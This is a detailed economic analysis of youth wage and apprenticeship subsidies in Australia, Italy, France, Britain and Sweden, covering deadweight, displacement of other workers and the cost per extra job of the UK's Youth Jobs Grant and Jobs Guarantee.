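The results come from *A Rapid Evaluation of Australia's COVID-Era Apprentice Wage Subsidy Programs* (Bowers, Rehill and Slaven, 2026), which began as a study for the Australian Treasury. The subsidy started everywhere at once, so the researchers had no region without it for comparison. Instead, they predicted how many people would have started an apprenticeship without the subsidy, using the pattern of earlier years and data on unemployment, vacancies, hours worked and business confidence. Their model predicted the fall in starts early in the pandemic well. The estimated effect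 was also similar in Western Australia, which avoided most of the lockdowns, so the pandemic probably didn't distort the results much.

Apprenticeship starts were 70% higher than predicted, an increase of 191,000 over seven quarters. Growth was strongest in occupations that don't require an apprenticeship. Starts rose by about 40% for carpenters and electricians, 150% for general clerks and 588% for office managers.

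A rise of 70% means that for every 170 people who started, 100 would have done so anyway. Deadweight was therefore about 59%, far lower than for the American tax credit. But this estimate counts apprenticeships rather than jobs, and people who ran training bodies told the researchers that some firms had converted existing staff into apprentices to collect the subsidy. The government tightened the rules on existing workers within weeks, and interviewees disagreed about how much this helped. With only seven interviews, the researchers can't tell how many of the 191,000 were conversions.

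The scheme may also have brought forward some apprenticeships that employers would have offered later, which probably explains why starts surged in the last quarter before it closed. There was a similar rush at the beginning, when the government had capped the scheme at 100,000 places. Some firms signed up more apprentices than they could supervise.

It was too soon to count completions, so Bowers and colleagues measured how many apprentices cancelled within 18 months. In the trades, cancellations were 0.7 percentage points lower than expected. In other occupations, they were seven points higher, on top of a usual rate of 30% to 40%. This fits the reports of existing staff converted to apprentices, who had little reason to continue once the 50% subsidy ended.

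The two payments cost about A$40,000 for each additional start and A$80,000 for each additional completion. Annual payments to employers rose from A$360 million before the pandemic to A$3.8 billion in 2021-22. The main results cover occupations and states, not age groups, so they don't show how many of the extra apprentices were young.

### A discount that changed nothing in Italy

Italy provides a cleaner test because similar firms faced different rules. In January 2007, the government raised employers' social security contributions for apprentices, who then had to be aged 18 to 29. Firms with more than nine employees, not counting apprentices, had to pay 10% of an apprentice's earnings, while smaller firms paid 1.5% in the first year and 3% in the second. For an apprentice earning €12,000 a year, a firm above the limit paid €1,200 a year, and a firm below it paid €180 in the first year.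 Before the reform, every firm had paid about €148.

Fenizia, Li and Citino (2025), in *The (In)effectiveness of Targeted Payroll Tax Reductions*, studied about a million firms with three to 15 employees. They found that the gap in apprentice numbers between firms on either side of the size limit did not change after the reform. The smaller firms paid less for each apprentice but didn't hire more of them or become more likely to keep them on permanently. They also didn't relabel existing staff as apprentices, replace apprentices more often or hire weaker candidates.

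Each €1 million of lost revenue supported an estimated 29 apprentices for a year, or about €34,000 each. That is almost three times what an apprentice earned. The estimate is also uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

Fenizia and colleagues conclude that firms' demand for apprentices hardly responds to price. They rule out several other explanations, including lack of awareness, since 80% of eligible firms that hired apprentices received the discount, and the financial crisis, since there was no effect in 2007, before it began. In a separate survey, firms that didn't take on apprentices most often said they didn't need more staff, while those that did mostly wanted to train someone before offering a permanent job. Few in either group gave cost as their main reason.

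*Are subsidies to apprenticeships a bad deal?*, an early draft by two of the researchers, Citino and Fenizia, found that the discount raised demand. The 2025 paper shows how a simpler method can produce this result. Hiring slowed after 2007, and it slowed more in larger firms, so comparing the average small firm with the average larger one makes the discount appear to have protected apprenticeships in small firms. Comparing firms close to the limit avoids this mistake, so the later finding is more reliable.

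The finding mostly shows whether larger firms cut back when apprentices became about €1,000 a year more expensive, because costs for the smaller firms barely changed in an apprentice's first year. The discount was worth about 8% of an apprentice's earnings. Fenizia and colleagues argue that this is large enough to matter, because subsidies of a similar size have raised employment elsewhere. But firms that don't respond to an 8% discount might still respond to a 50% one, as the Australian results suggest.

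### France's large grants

France had already reformed its apprenticeships in 2018. It made training centres easier to open and replaced four payments to employers with one, worth up to €7,325 over three years. Only firms with fewer than 250 workers could claim it, and only for qualifications up to the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school.

In July 2020, the government added an emergency grant for the first year of an apprenticeship, worth up to €8,000 for an adult and €5,000 for an apprentice under 18. Employers of any size could claim it for qualifications up to master's level, although large firms had to employ enough apprentices or increase their number. *Les conséquences de la diminution des dépenses publiques en faveur de l'apprentissage*, by the members of parliament Maurel and Mercier (2026), traces what happened next.

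| Year | New apprenticeship contracts | Grant for an adult apprentice in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 367,000 | Up to €4,125, smaller firms and lower qualifications only |
| 2021 | 733,000 | Up to €8,000 |
| 2022 | 835,000 | Up to €8,000 |
| 2024 | 891,000 | €6,000 |
| 2025 | 847,000 | €5,000, or €2,000 in firms with 250 or more workers |
| 2026 | About 800,000 (forecast) | €750 to €5,000, depending on firm size and qualification |

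Most of the growth came from higher education. Between 2018 and 2024, starts for qualifications up to the baccalauréat rose by 76%, while starts for bachelor's and master's degrees rose by 415%, according to *L'apprentissage en France*, a French Treasury note (Barde, Gantois and colleagues, 2025). By 2024, 61% of new apprentices were in higher education, up from 39%.

Yet apprenticeships seem to help most at the lower levels. Among young people who left education in 2021 with a basic vocational certificate, 63% of apprentices were in work 18 months later, compared with 36% of those who had studied for it at school. The difference was small for people with master's degrees. Employers choose their apprentices, so part of the 27-point gap probably reflects whom they chose.

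The economic research institute OFCE (2026) estimates that France's public spending on apprenticeships rose from €6.8 billion in 2018 to €24.1 billion in 2024. This includes training, tax relief and benefits as well as grants to employers. Using a narrower definition, Barde and colleagues estimate that France spent €14,700 per apprentice in 2023 and Germany €4,700.

### How much did the French grants add?

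An earlier analysis, OFCE's *Apprentissage un bilan des années folles*, estimated that the emergency grant was responsible for 460,000 of the 540,000 apprentices France gained since 2018. France had about 970,000 apprentices at the end of 2022. If the estimate is right, 510,000 of them, or 53%, would have had places without the grant. That share is a rough measure of deadweight and is close to the Australian figure.

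However, an extra apprentice is not always an extra worker. The same analysis concluded that substitution was very large, so many of these apprentices took the place of other workers. Others were students who began to count as employed when they signed a contract. France had almost 600,000 more apprentices at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2018, but the number of unemployed people aged 15 to 29 rose from 942,000 in 2019 to 1.03 million in 2025.

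The number of contracts also overstates how many people benefited. Only 463,000 of the 847,000 contracts signed in 2025 were for first-time apprentices. The rest went to people who had finished or left an earlier apprenticeship. OFCE suggests that paying the whole grant in the first year may have encouraged successive short contracts, since each new contract could bring a new grant.

The cuts also help test how much the grants mattered. In January 2025, most of the emergency grant lapsed because parliament had not passed a budget, and starts were 15% lower than a year before. In March, after the grant had returned, they were 11% higher than a year before. Employers clearly respond to the grant, but the rebound suggests that many had only delayed hiring, and January is a quiet month for starts.

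Apprenticeship starts fell by only 4.9% over the whole of 2025, although the grant for large firms had been cut from €6,000 to €2,000. Those firms' share of new contracts fell by just 0.4 percentage points. They would apparently have taken on most of their apprentices for €2,000, so much of the earlier €6,000 was deadweight. Starts fell by 7.7% in higher education and by 0.7% at lower levels. OFCE attributes the fall mostly to the cuts, but the labour market also weakened that year, and the lower grants may take longer to have their full effect.

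The grant has fallen most for degree-level apprentices. Since March 2026, large firms have received €750 for each one, and small firms €2,000. For lower qualifications, small firms still get €5,000. The grant is better targeted than in 2020, but €5,000 is less than the €7,325 that the same firms could have received over three years in 2019. The employers' federation Medef reported in July (*Apprentissage*, 2026) that the labour minister had promised to keep the grants at their current level.

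### When does a grant add places?

The size of the grant explains part of the difference between countries, but firms' reasons for taking on apprentices also matter. Bowers and colleagues review research that distinguishes firms that want cheap labour now from firms that are training their future staff. Firms that want cheap labour respond strongly to a subsidy, but they have less reason to continue the training when the money runs out. Firms that train for the future mainly hire when they expect to need people, as the Italian survey suggests. In Germany, a bonus for taking on disadvantaged school-leavers usually did not change whom firms hired.

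The most encouraging results are for the Australian trades, where apprenticeship starts rose by 63% and cancellations did not increase. Many trades require a formal qualification, so apprentices have a reason to finish, and a firm can't easily relabel an office worker as a trainee electrician. A grant limited to new recruits in such trades should waste less money than one open to everyone, but it would still pay for many apprentices whom firms would have trained anyway.

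Paying employers can't solve a lack of applicants. *Direct and indirect effects of subsidized dual apprenticeships* (Crépon and Premand, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in Côte d'Ivoire in which apprentices received a subsidy to make up for their low wages. More young people came forward, and firms filled empty places. Four years after the experiment began, the young people were doing more complex work and earning more. This approach might help fill Germany's empty training places, but it would do little in England, where applicants far outnumber vacancies.

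England's payment of £2,000 to smaller firms is aimed at the right problem but is probably too small. The government also covers the full cost of the training, but the firm still has to pay and supervise the apprentice. For the English hotel that spent more than £33,000 training a chef, £2,000 would have covered about 6% of the net cost. That share is much closer to the Italian discount than to Australia's 50% wage subsidy.

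## Do subsidised young workers take jobs from other people?

Subsidised young workers often take jobs from other people, but how many depends on the scheme and the labour market. In Sweden in the 1990s, every 100 subsidised jobs replaced about 65 ordinary ones. In Britain in 1998, when the economy was growing, researchers found no sign that a programme for unemployed young people took work from slightly older people. Most evaluations of hiring subsidies don't look for such losses.

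### Why most evaluations miss the effect

Suppose 200 young people are looking for work in a town with 60 vacancies, so each has a 30% chance of a job. A subsidy for 100 of them makes employers twice as likely to hire them as the others, but creates no new vacancies. Now 40 of the subsidised people and 20 of the others find work. An evaluator who compares the two groups reports a gain of 20 percentage points. The true gain for the subsidised group is ten points, because 30 of them would have found work anyway. The total number hired is still 60.

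The evaluator has used people whom the scheme harmed to estimate what would have happened without it, and has also ignored the ten jobs they lost. Matching the groups more carefully wouldn't help, and neither would a lottery, because the people who lose the lottery still have to compete with the winners.

Reviews that combine many such studies also don't measure whether other people lose jobs. Youth Futures Foundation (2023), a British organisation that works on youth employment, reviewed wage subsidies in high-income countries to see whether they helped young people into unsubsidised jobs. To measure job losses among other people, researchers need to compare people who got no help in places where the scheme ran with similar people in places where it didn't.

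### A French experiment that measured the losses

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, made this comparison for a French scheme that helped young graduates find work. Participants were under 30 with at least two years of higher education, and most had been looking for work for six months or more. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, who met them at least once a week and looked for suitable vacancies. The agency earned up to €2,100 per person, but received the last 35% only if the person was still in work six months after finding a job.

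The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they drew lots to decide whether the agencies in each area would offer help to none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the eligible job seekers. They then drew lots within each area to choose who would get the offer.

The researchers surveyed the job seekers eight months later. Their main results cover the 11,806 who had not reported having a job at the start. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on the share with a lasting job, meaning a permanent one or a contract of at least six months. That share was about 38% in areas without the scheme.

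| Group | Offered help, compared with others in the same area | Not offered help, compared with areas without the scheme | Offered help, compared with areas without the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +2.5 | −2.1 | +0.3 |
| Men | +3.7 | −4.3 | −0.6 |
| Women | +1.9 | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Weak labour markets | +6.6 | −7.7 | −1.1 |
| Other labour markets | +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

Most of the 2.5-point gap arose because people who were not offered help did worse than they would have without the scheme. Their loss of 2.1 points is uncertain, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. An ordinary trial would have produced only the first column of figures, and the scheme would have looked like a modest success.

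The evidence of harm is stronger for weak labour markets, meaning areas with above-average unemployment. Among people who joined the experiment there between April and July 2008, as the recession was starting, those not offered help lost 7.7 points, and the difference from other labour markets was statistically significant. The gap between people who were offered help and neighbours who were not was also widest in these areas, so an ordinary trial would have made the scheme look most effective where it did the most harm.

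The researchers had no good explanation for why men lost more than women. They expected larger losses in occupations that many graduates want to enter, such as teaching, because more of the competitors there were eligible for help. They found this for fixed-term contracts, where the loss was about three times as large as in the whole sample, but not for lasting jobs overall. The losses also did not clearly grow as the agencies offered help to more people in an area. But only 19% of young job seekers were eligible, so even offering help to 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young job seekers who were offered it by less than ten percentage points.

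In the main results, only 43% of the people offered help took it up. For every 1,000 who did, Crépon and colleagues estimate that 36 more had lasting jobs after eight months. But the same areas had about 2,300 eligible people who received no help, and 48 of them missed out on a lasting job as a result. That implies a net loss of 12 jobs, although the researchers stress that the true figure could be zero. Comparing people who did and did not get help in the same areas would have suggested a gain of 57 jobs. The net figure leaves out job seekers who were not eligible, such as those with less education, because the researchers had no good data on them.

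After a year, the effects on lasting jobs had disappeared for both groups. The scheme had helped some graduates find work a few months sooner, while others had to wait longer.

### What carries over to subsidies

The French experiment tested job-search help, not a subsidy, so its result of roughly zero net jobs doesn't mean that subsidies create none. Helping people find work doesn't make them cheaper to employ, which leaves firms little reason to hire more people than they had planned. A subsidy lowers the cost of employing them, so it can create jobs that job-search help can't.

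However, a subsidy gives employers a direct reason to prefer one applicant over another, so it could harm the other applicants more. The warning about comparison groups applies to both kinds of scheme. Many of the young people in Kickstart's comparison group were probably looking for similar jobs. If participants took jobs from them, the official estimate of an 11-point gain is too high. The record number of vacancies in late 2021 probably kept such losses small, but the government didn't measure them.

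### Britain's New Deal for Young People

The New Deal for Young People is a closer test because it included a hiring subsidy. From 1998, people aged 18 to 24 had to join once they had claimed unemployment benefit for six months. They got up to four months of intensive help finding a job. Those still out of work then had to choose between full-time education or training, voluntary work, a government environmental project and a subsidised job. Employers received £60 a week for six months and £750 towards training. Blundell and Meghir (2001), in *Active labour market policy vs employment tax credits*, estimate that the weekly payment was about 40% of the average starting wage in these jobs.

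The programme began in 12 pilot areas in January 1998, three months before the rest of the country. *Evaluating the Employment Impact of a Mandatory Job Search Program* (Blundell, Costa Dias and colleagues, 2004) used this head start and the age limit to test whether employers hired people under 25 instead of slightly older ones. If they did, the older group should have done worse in the pilot areas than elsewhere. Such substitution would make the programme look better than it was when young people were compared with the older group in the same area, but not when they were compared with young people in areas where the programme had not yet started.

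Van Reenen (2004), who worked on the research, reports in *Active Labor Market Policies and the British New Deal* that the two comparisons gave almost the same answer. The New Deal raised young men's chance of finding a job within four months by 11.0 percentage points compared with young men in other areas, and by 10.4 points compared with men aged 25 to 30 in the same areas. The older men did 1.6 points better than men their age in other areas.

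These results can't rule out moderate losses. The 1.6-point estimate has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so a loss of six points for the older men would also fit the data. An effect on wages could also hide losses. If the programme made more people compete for jobs, employers could fill vacancies without raising pay, and might then hire more people of every age. The test is also weak evidence about subsidies in particular, because only about 4% of the young men in the national data went into subsidised jobs.

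People just over an age limit should be the most likely to lose out, since they are almost identical to those just under it. Van Reenen therefore also compared men aged 24 and 25, and estimated a gain of 6.8 points, against 5.3 points for the wider age groups. Losses among the 25-year-olds would make the estimated gain larger, but the difference between the two estimates is well within the margin of error.

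Other studies that use age limits face the same problem. Part of the 10-point gain from Belgium's Win-Win plan could be jobs that people just over the limit lost. This is less of a concern for the American tax credit results, because replacing people just over the age limit with people just under it would have created a gap in hiring between the two groups, and the researchers found none.

Evidence on the wider economy also suggests that the New Deal did little harm. The minister Baroness Blackstone told the UK Parliament that an independent evaluation had found little sign of employers hiring 18-to-24-year-olds instead of older workers (Hansard, 2001). *The macroeconomic impact of the New Deal for Young People* estimates a modest overall gain and emphasises the programme's effect on wage pressure. But British unemployment was falling at the time, which should have made it easier for people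 who missed out on one job to find another.

An earlier British scheme, Workstart, seems to have done worse. It paid employers to hire long-term unemployed people, and Van Reenen cites a 1994 analysis in which only 17% of the subsidised vacancies were new jobs. Employers often hired the long-term unemployed in place of people who had been out of work for less time. But the analysis had no good comparison group.

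### Sweden's subsidised jobs

Dahlberg and Forslund (1999), in *Direct displacement effects of labour market programmes*, found much larger losses in Sweden. They followed 260 municipalities from 1987 to 1996, when unemployment rose from about 2% to almost 8%, and examined how ordinary employment changed as the number of people on government programmes rose or fell. For every 100 people in subsidised jobs, there were about 65 fewer ordinary jobs. Training programmes had no significant effect, which makes sense because trainees were not supposed to do a firm's normal work. Dahlberg and Forslund (2005), the journal version, reported the same 65% using 250 municipalities.

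If the estimate is right, 100 subsidised jobs raised total employment by only 35, well below the 50% that the British government assumed for Kickstart. The estimate accounts for deadweight, substitution and crowding out within the municipality, but not for jobs lost elsewhere or effects through wages.

Swedish employers were not supposed to use these programmes to replace ordinary workers. Relief work, which consisted mostly of temporary jobs in local public services, was only for tasks beyond the employer's normal budget. Another programme, youth practice, gave employers workers under 25 almost for free, and its rules also warned against replacing regular jobs. Given the 65% figure, such rules seem not to have been enough. Earlier Swedish studies had also found strong evidence that youth programmes crowded out ordinary jobs, especially those of other young people.

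Dahlberg and Forslund had no usable data on Sweden's subsidies for ordinary recruitment, so their estimate is a better guide to fully paid temporary jobs than to tax credits or cash grants for hiring.

The estimate could also be too high. The Swedish government gave more programme money to areas with more job seekers, so a town that was losing ordinary jobs would have gained subsidised ones even if the subsidies did no harm. Dahlberg and Forslund suggest using past unemployment and programme numbers to correct for this, but that requires assumptions that a lottery would not. Still, Calmfors, Forslund and Hemström (2001) reviewed the Swedish research in *Does active labour market policy work?* and also concluded that subsidised employment seems to displace regular jobs.

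Such losses don't always cancel out the gains, as the 2022 German study of whole local labour markets showed.

### When are the losses large?

Firms may not create enough new vacancies for everybody who is looking for work. In the town with 60 vacancies, employers would need to fill 90 to double the subsidised group's chance of a job without harming the others. Standard economic models of job search assume that firms eventually create the extra vacancies, because hiring is quicker and cheaper when more good candidates apply.

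In Crépon and colleagues' model, firms create some extra vacancies, but too few to prevent displacement. A restaurant with one kitchen gains less from a tenth cook than from a ninth, so if the starting wage is fixed, the owner eventually stops hiring. In a recession, firms hire few people because they have too little work for them, not because they can't find staff. Helping some people to search better then mostly moves them ahead of others in the queue. This fits the large losses in France's weak labour markets. It may also fit the contrast between Sweden in the 1990s and Britain in 1998, although those programmes differed in other ways.

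Unlike job-search help, a subsidy can persuade the restaurant to hire the tenth cook. Whether other workers lose then depends on how similar they are to the subsidised ones. Dahlberg and Forslund derive a formula for this, which for a small cost reduction in a competitive industry can be written as:

fall in unsubsidised work = share × (substitution − sales response) × fall in cost

Here "share" is the subsidised workers' share of the industry's costs, and "fall in cost" is the percentage by which the subsidy cuts the cost of employing them. "Substitution" measures how easily firms can swap one group of workers for the other, and "sales response" is the percentage rise in sales when prices fall by 1%.

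Suppose subsidised workers account for 10% of costs, a subsidy makes them 10% cheaper, and the sales response is 1. If subsidised and unsubsidised workers do nearly the same work, with a substitution figure of 3, unsubsidised work falls by 2%. If they do quite different work, with a figure of 0.5, unsubsidised work rises by 0.5%, because lower prices bring in customers and firms need more of both groups. A subsidy for 24-year-old shop assistants is therefore likely to reduce work for 25-year-old shop assistants, while a subsidy for trainee carpenters may do little harm to qualified carpenters and could even help them.

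The formula also implies that adding 1,000 places to a large scheme harms other workers more than adding them to a small one, so a pilot can look harmless even if a national version would harm other workers.

### What if there are fewer junior posts?

Suppose vacancies in the town fall from 60 to 30 because firms need fewer junior staff. Without a subsidy, each of the 200 job seekers has a 15% chance of a job. If employers are again twice as likely to choose the 100 subsidised people, 20 of them and ten of the others find work. An evaluator would still report that the subsidy had doubled people's chances, even though half the jobs had gone.

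Whether a subsidy can bring any of those jobs back depends on why they disappeared. If a junior worker costs a firm slightly more than they produce, a subsidy may make the job worthwhile again. If the firm no longer needs a person to do the work, for example because AI now does it, a modest subsidy won't bring the job back and can only influence who gets the remaining ones.

A subsidy that shifts jobs from one group to another can still reduce long-term unemployment if the people who miss out soon find other work, as the French graduates did within a year. If the fall in junior posts is permanent, the people who miss out may not catch up, and the subsidy would pass the scarring from one group to another. With an age limit of 25, the group that misses out would include 25- and 26-year-olds who had never found a first job.

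## What does one additional job cost, and which design features lower the cost?

In Cominetti and colleagues' central estimates, an extra year of work for one young person in Britain costs the government about £37,000 through a targeted hiring subsidy and more than £130,000 through a payroll tax cut. The subsidy figure rests on assumed rates of deadweight, meaning hires that employers would have made anyway, and the true cost could be more than three times as high. There is little good evidence on which rules reduce deadweight.

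### How the comparison works

Cominetti and colleagues divide a policy's first-year cost to the government by the extra years of work it creates in that year. Two people who each work for six months count as one, and a 25-hour week counts the same as a full-time one. The table compares two possible tax cuts with the two schemes the government launched in 2026.

| Policy | Cost to the government per year | Extra jobs | Cost per extra year of work |
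|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the old National Insurance threshold for under-25s | £1.0 billion | 7,100 | £137,000 |
| Scrap employer National Insurance for under-25s | £5.1 billion | 38,500 | £132,000 |
| Youth Jobs Grant | £60 million | 2,800 | £37,000 |
| Jobs Guarantee | £330 million | 17,500 | £38,000 |

For the two schemes, the figures in the last column are higher than the cost divided by the number of jobs, because many of the jobs last less than a year.

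The two tax cuts cost about the same per job, although one is five times as large, because the number of jobs created and the total cost both rise in proportion to the size of the cut. In the model, a 1% fall in labour costs raises youth employment by 0.2%. Employers started paying the tax at £9,100 of yearly earnings until April 2025, when the government lowered the threshold to £5,000. Restoring the £9,100 threshold for workers aged 21 to 24 would save employers £615 a year on each one who earns more than that. If the worker costs £27,000 a year to employ, the saving is 2.3%, which creates about one job for every 220 workers. The government gives up £615 on each of the 220, or about £135,000 per additional job.

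The cost per additional job would halve, to around £67,000, if employers responded as strongly as the UK's official forecaster assumes. That would still be well above the central estimates for the targeted schemes.

The yardstick leaves out the taxes the extra workers pay and the benefits they stop claiming. Cominetti and colleagues put these at £6,400 a year for someone aged 21 to 24 who moves from Universal Credit into 25 hours a week at the minimum wage, and £3,900 for someone aged 18 to 20. Subtracting £6,400 would lower the cost per extra job by about a sixth for the targeted schemes and barely change it for the tax cuts.

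It also leaves out jobs that continue after the subsidy ends. In Sweden, counting the later years and the gains among older workers roughly halved the estimated cost of the youth tax cut. If the same happened in Britain and employers also responded twice as strongly as the model assumes, scrapping the tax would cost about £34,000 per extra year of work. The targeted schemes would probably have some lasting effect too, so they would still be cheaper, but by much less than the table shows.

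A targeted scheme is also much smaller. Cominetti and colleagues want to quadruple the number of grants to 80,000 a year and open the Jobs Guarantee to people who have been out of work for 12 months. They calculate that this would create 37,000 extra jobs for a total of £740 million a year, about as many jobs as scrapping the tax would. But the jobs from the tax cut would last all year, and by the briefing's own measure the targeted scheme's 37,000 jobs amount to only about 20,000 years of work. The tax cut would therefore produce almost twice as much work, at seven times the cost.

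### The Youth Jobs Grant

The grant opened on 30 June 2026 and will pay for up to 60,000 jobs over three years. It is for young people who have been out of work for at least six months but don't yet qualify for the Jobs Guarantee. Employers must offer at least 25 hours a week for 16 weeks, at or above the minimum wage. Under the scheme's terms, set out in *Youth Jobs Grant*, the first £1,800 depends on the person working 50 hours by the sixth week, and the other £1,200 on 300 hours by the eighteenth. Employers who miss the first target are checked again at week ten.

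A large firm can have up to 20% of its staff on the grant at once. The job must not displace existing workers, but it can be one the firm was going to fill anyway. Xiaowei Xu of the Institute for Fiscal Studies warned in FE Week's *Paying employers to hire youth risks huge waste* that offering £3,000 without checking whether jobs are additional could mean paying for many hires that firms would have made anyway.

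Cominetti and colleagues assume that 86% of subsidised hires would have happened anyway, halfway between the 76% that employers reported under the Youth Contract and the 96% drawn from research on the American tax credit. The government pays £3,000 for each of 20,000 hires a year, or £60 million. On that assumption, 2,800 of the hires are extra, and each extra hire costs about £21,400.

The published figure is £37,000 because Cominetti and colleagues adjust the cost, in an annex, for the chance that someone who moves into work is still employed 12 months later. They don't give that chance, but dividing £21,400 by £37,000 implies that it is about 58%. The adjustment overstates the grant's cost because it counts a job that ends after 11 months as no work at all. But people whom firms hire only because of the grant may be less likely to stay than other new starters. If every extra job ended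 after 18 weeks, the cost would be about £62,000 per year of work.

The estimated cost of an extra year of work also depends on the assumed deadweight. It is about £22,000 at 76% deadweight and £134,000 at 96%, with the higher figure about the same as the cost through a tax cut.

The assumed 86% deadweight is possible even though only 44% of the group would find work within a year without help. Around 270,000 young people could qualify in a year, and about 120,000 of them would find work anyway. The government has only 20,000 grants a year, so it could spend the whole budget on hires that employers would have made without the grant.

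The grant is also worth most to employers when jobs don't last long. The Intergenerational Foundation's *A generational challenge* (2026) cites an Institute for Fiscal Studies estimate that the grant cuts the cost of employing someone for six months by around 30%. For a worker aged 21 or over on the minimum wage of £12.71 an hour, £3,000 covers nearly four-fifths of the wages for 300 hours of work. The first payment is almost three times that worker's wages for 50 hours, and the employer can keep it if the worker leaves before the second is due. Employers may spend the money only on the costs of employing the person, but these include recruitment, training and management, and the government does not check the spending in detail.

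### The Jobs Guarantee

The Jobs Guarantee pays for six months of part-time work for young people who have been on Universal Credit and looking for work for 18 months. It began in six areas in April 2026, ahead of the national launch. One organisation in each of 25 areas must find every participant a job and support them before and during it, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *National Jobs Guarantee Scheme Grant Guidance* (2026). The government also refunds the employer up to £250 for costs such as a uniform. Claimants must take part if the jobcentre refers them.

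Unlike Kickstart, the scheme allows employers to fill existing vacancies with participants. Employers must declare that no current worker or contractor will lose their job or hours, and the local organisation makes spot checks. The first participants took administrative, shop and warehouse jobs at Boots, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government's Jobs Guarantee turns promise into paycheques for young people* (2026). Large retailers regularly recruit for jobs like these, so other applicants might have filled some of them anyway.

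Cominetti and colleagues therefore had to guess how many of the jobs would be extra. Their lowest estimate of deadweight is zero, which assumes that every job is new and no participant would otherwise have found work. Their highest is 83%, their figure for Kickstart. Their central estimate of 42% is the midpoint of the two and isn't based on evidence that it is the most likely figure.

The 83% comes from the official estimate that, after two years, Kickstart had put 11 more people in work for every 100 who took part. Of the 65 who had a job at that point, 54 (83%) would have had one anyway. The calculation leaves out the other 35, who also had subsidised jobs but were out of work after two years.

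The 83% deadweight figure is a poor measure of whether the six-month jobs themselves were additional, because it describes who was working long after those jobs had ended. A better guide is that participants did 41 fewer days of ordinary work than the comparison group during the six months, roughly a quarter to a third of the period, depending on whether the figure counts weekends. On this measure, deadweight was much lower, although the measure doesn't count the people who might have filled the same vacancies.

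The table shows what an extra year of work would cost under different assumptions if the government funds 30,000 jobs a year for £330 million. Each job lasts six months, so the cost per job is doubled to give the cost of a full year.

| Share of jobs that add nothing | Basis for the figure | Extra jobs | Cost per extra year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Every job is new | 30,000 | £22,000 |
| 42% | Midpoint used by Cominetti and colleagues | 17,400 | £38,000 |
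| 50% | Government's assumption for Kickstart | 15,000 | £44,000 |
| 65% | Sweden's subsidised jobs in the 1990s | 10,500 | £63,000 |
| 83% | Kickstart participants after two years | 5,100 | £130,000 |

The cost rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Going from 0% to 42% adds £16,000, and going from 42% to 83% adds another £92,000. If every value between 0% and 83% were equally likely, the average cost would be about £47,000, well above the cost at the midpoint. The value could also exceed 83%, since the lower estimate of Kickstart's effect, six more people in work per 100, implies 91%.

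Doubling the Jobs Guarantee's cost assumes that nobody stays in their job after six months, whereas the calculation for the grant allows for people who do, which makes the Jobs Guarantee look worse by comparison. If a quarter of participants stayed for another six months, the central estimate would fall from £38,000 to about £30,000. A quarter is close to the share of Kickstart participants who were still with their employer three months after the funding ended.

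### Paying only for growth

A government could subsidise a hire only if the firm's total workforce grows. Suppose a care home with 50 staff replaces ten leavers every year. It could claim the Youth Jobs Grant for all ten replacements if they were eligible, since the grant's limit is 20% of staff. With a growth rule, it would get nothing until it employed a 51st person.

Limiting the subsidy to firms that grow would remove many payments for routine replacements, but it would still reward firms that were going to grow anyway. It would also exclude a firm that cuts five jobs instead of ten because of the subsidy. The tax authority already has monthly payroll records, so checking the size of a single firm should be fairly easy. It would be harder to stop a group of companies from moving staff between its firms to create growth on paper. Cominetti and colleagues do not estimate what such a rule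 would save.

They do recommend a weaker rule, limiting the Jobs Guarantee to new posts. Kickstart had the same rule, but the government did little to enforce it. The rule would also make it harder for local organisations to find every participant a job, which is the scheme's central promise.

### Minimum duration and repayment

The Youth Contract paid employers in full only if the person worked at least 30 hours a week for 26 weeks, with smaller payments for shorter or part-time jobs. Cominetti and colleagues also want the Youth Jobs Grant to make its last payment only at the end of six months. But employers reported 76% deadweight (hires that would have happened anyway) under the Youth Contract, so a minimum duration may do little to reduce it.

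Paying employers only if workers stay can lower the cost per year of work by making the extra jobs last longer. With 86% deadweight, a year of work costs about £62,000 if the extra jobs last 18 weeks and about £43,000 if they last 26 weeks. But employers can't be sure of getting the money. About a third of Kickstart participants left early, some for a better job. An employer who expects this will count on only part of the payment, or choose the applicants who seem most likely to stay, who may also be the most likely to find work without help.

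Germany went further and made employers repay part of a subsidy if they dismissed the worker within a set period after it ended. Cominetti and colleagues report an estimated deadweight of 20% to 30% for this scheme. If the Youth Jobs Grant had the same deadweight, an extra year of work would cost only about £7,000.

A repayment rule alone is unlikely to have such a large effect. The German scheme was for job seekers with particular difficulties, many of whom might not have found work without it. The estimate comes from research published in 2008 that looked at what happened to the subsidised workers, so it may also have missed jobs that other people lost.

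Repayment rules also mean that employers may owe money if a new worker turns out to be unsuitable. Small firms may be especially reluctant to take that risk on someone with no work history. The government has to find out why each worker left and recover the money, and it may get nothing back from a firm that has closed. Holding back the last payment is simpler because there is no debt to collect.

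Employers can also share the cost from the start. The Institute for Fiscal Studies argued in *Young people* that a British scheme would be more likely to help young people if employers had "skin in the game", but that it might then be hard to recruit enough of them. The Jobs Guarantee avoids this difficulty by covering the whole wage, but that gives employers less reason to care whether the work is useful.

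### Targeting by time out of work

Among young people who have been looking for work on Universal Credit for six to 12 months, 57% find a job within a year, compared with 35% of those who have been looking for longer. A smaller share of subsidies for the second group should therefore go to hires that would have happened anyway. The government can check how long someone has been claiming from its own records, so employers don't have to ask applicants about their benefits the way American firms did.

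But targeting people who have been out of work for longer makes the schemes smaller and means help arrives later, when more harm may have been done. Limiting eligibility to Universal Credit claimants also excludes many young people, because 37% of those not in education, employment or training receive no means-tested benefits.

From April 2027, the Department for Work and Pensions will offer the Jobs Guarantee after 12 months instead of 18, and will also offer it, on a voluntary basis, to young people who receive extra Universal Credit because of their health. Cominetti and colleagues had recommended both changes. Offering the guarantee earlier may weaken the Youth Jobs Grant, which excludes anyone who qualifies for the guarantee. The grant would then mainly cover people who have been out of work for six to 12 months, who are the most likely to find a job without it.

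### Automatic payment

Sweden's payroll tax cut reached almost every eligible employer because payroll software applied it. The Youth Jobs Grant is only partly automatic. Once someone has started work, the government checks their hours and pay against tax records, so employers don't need to send in payslips.

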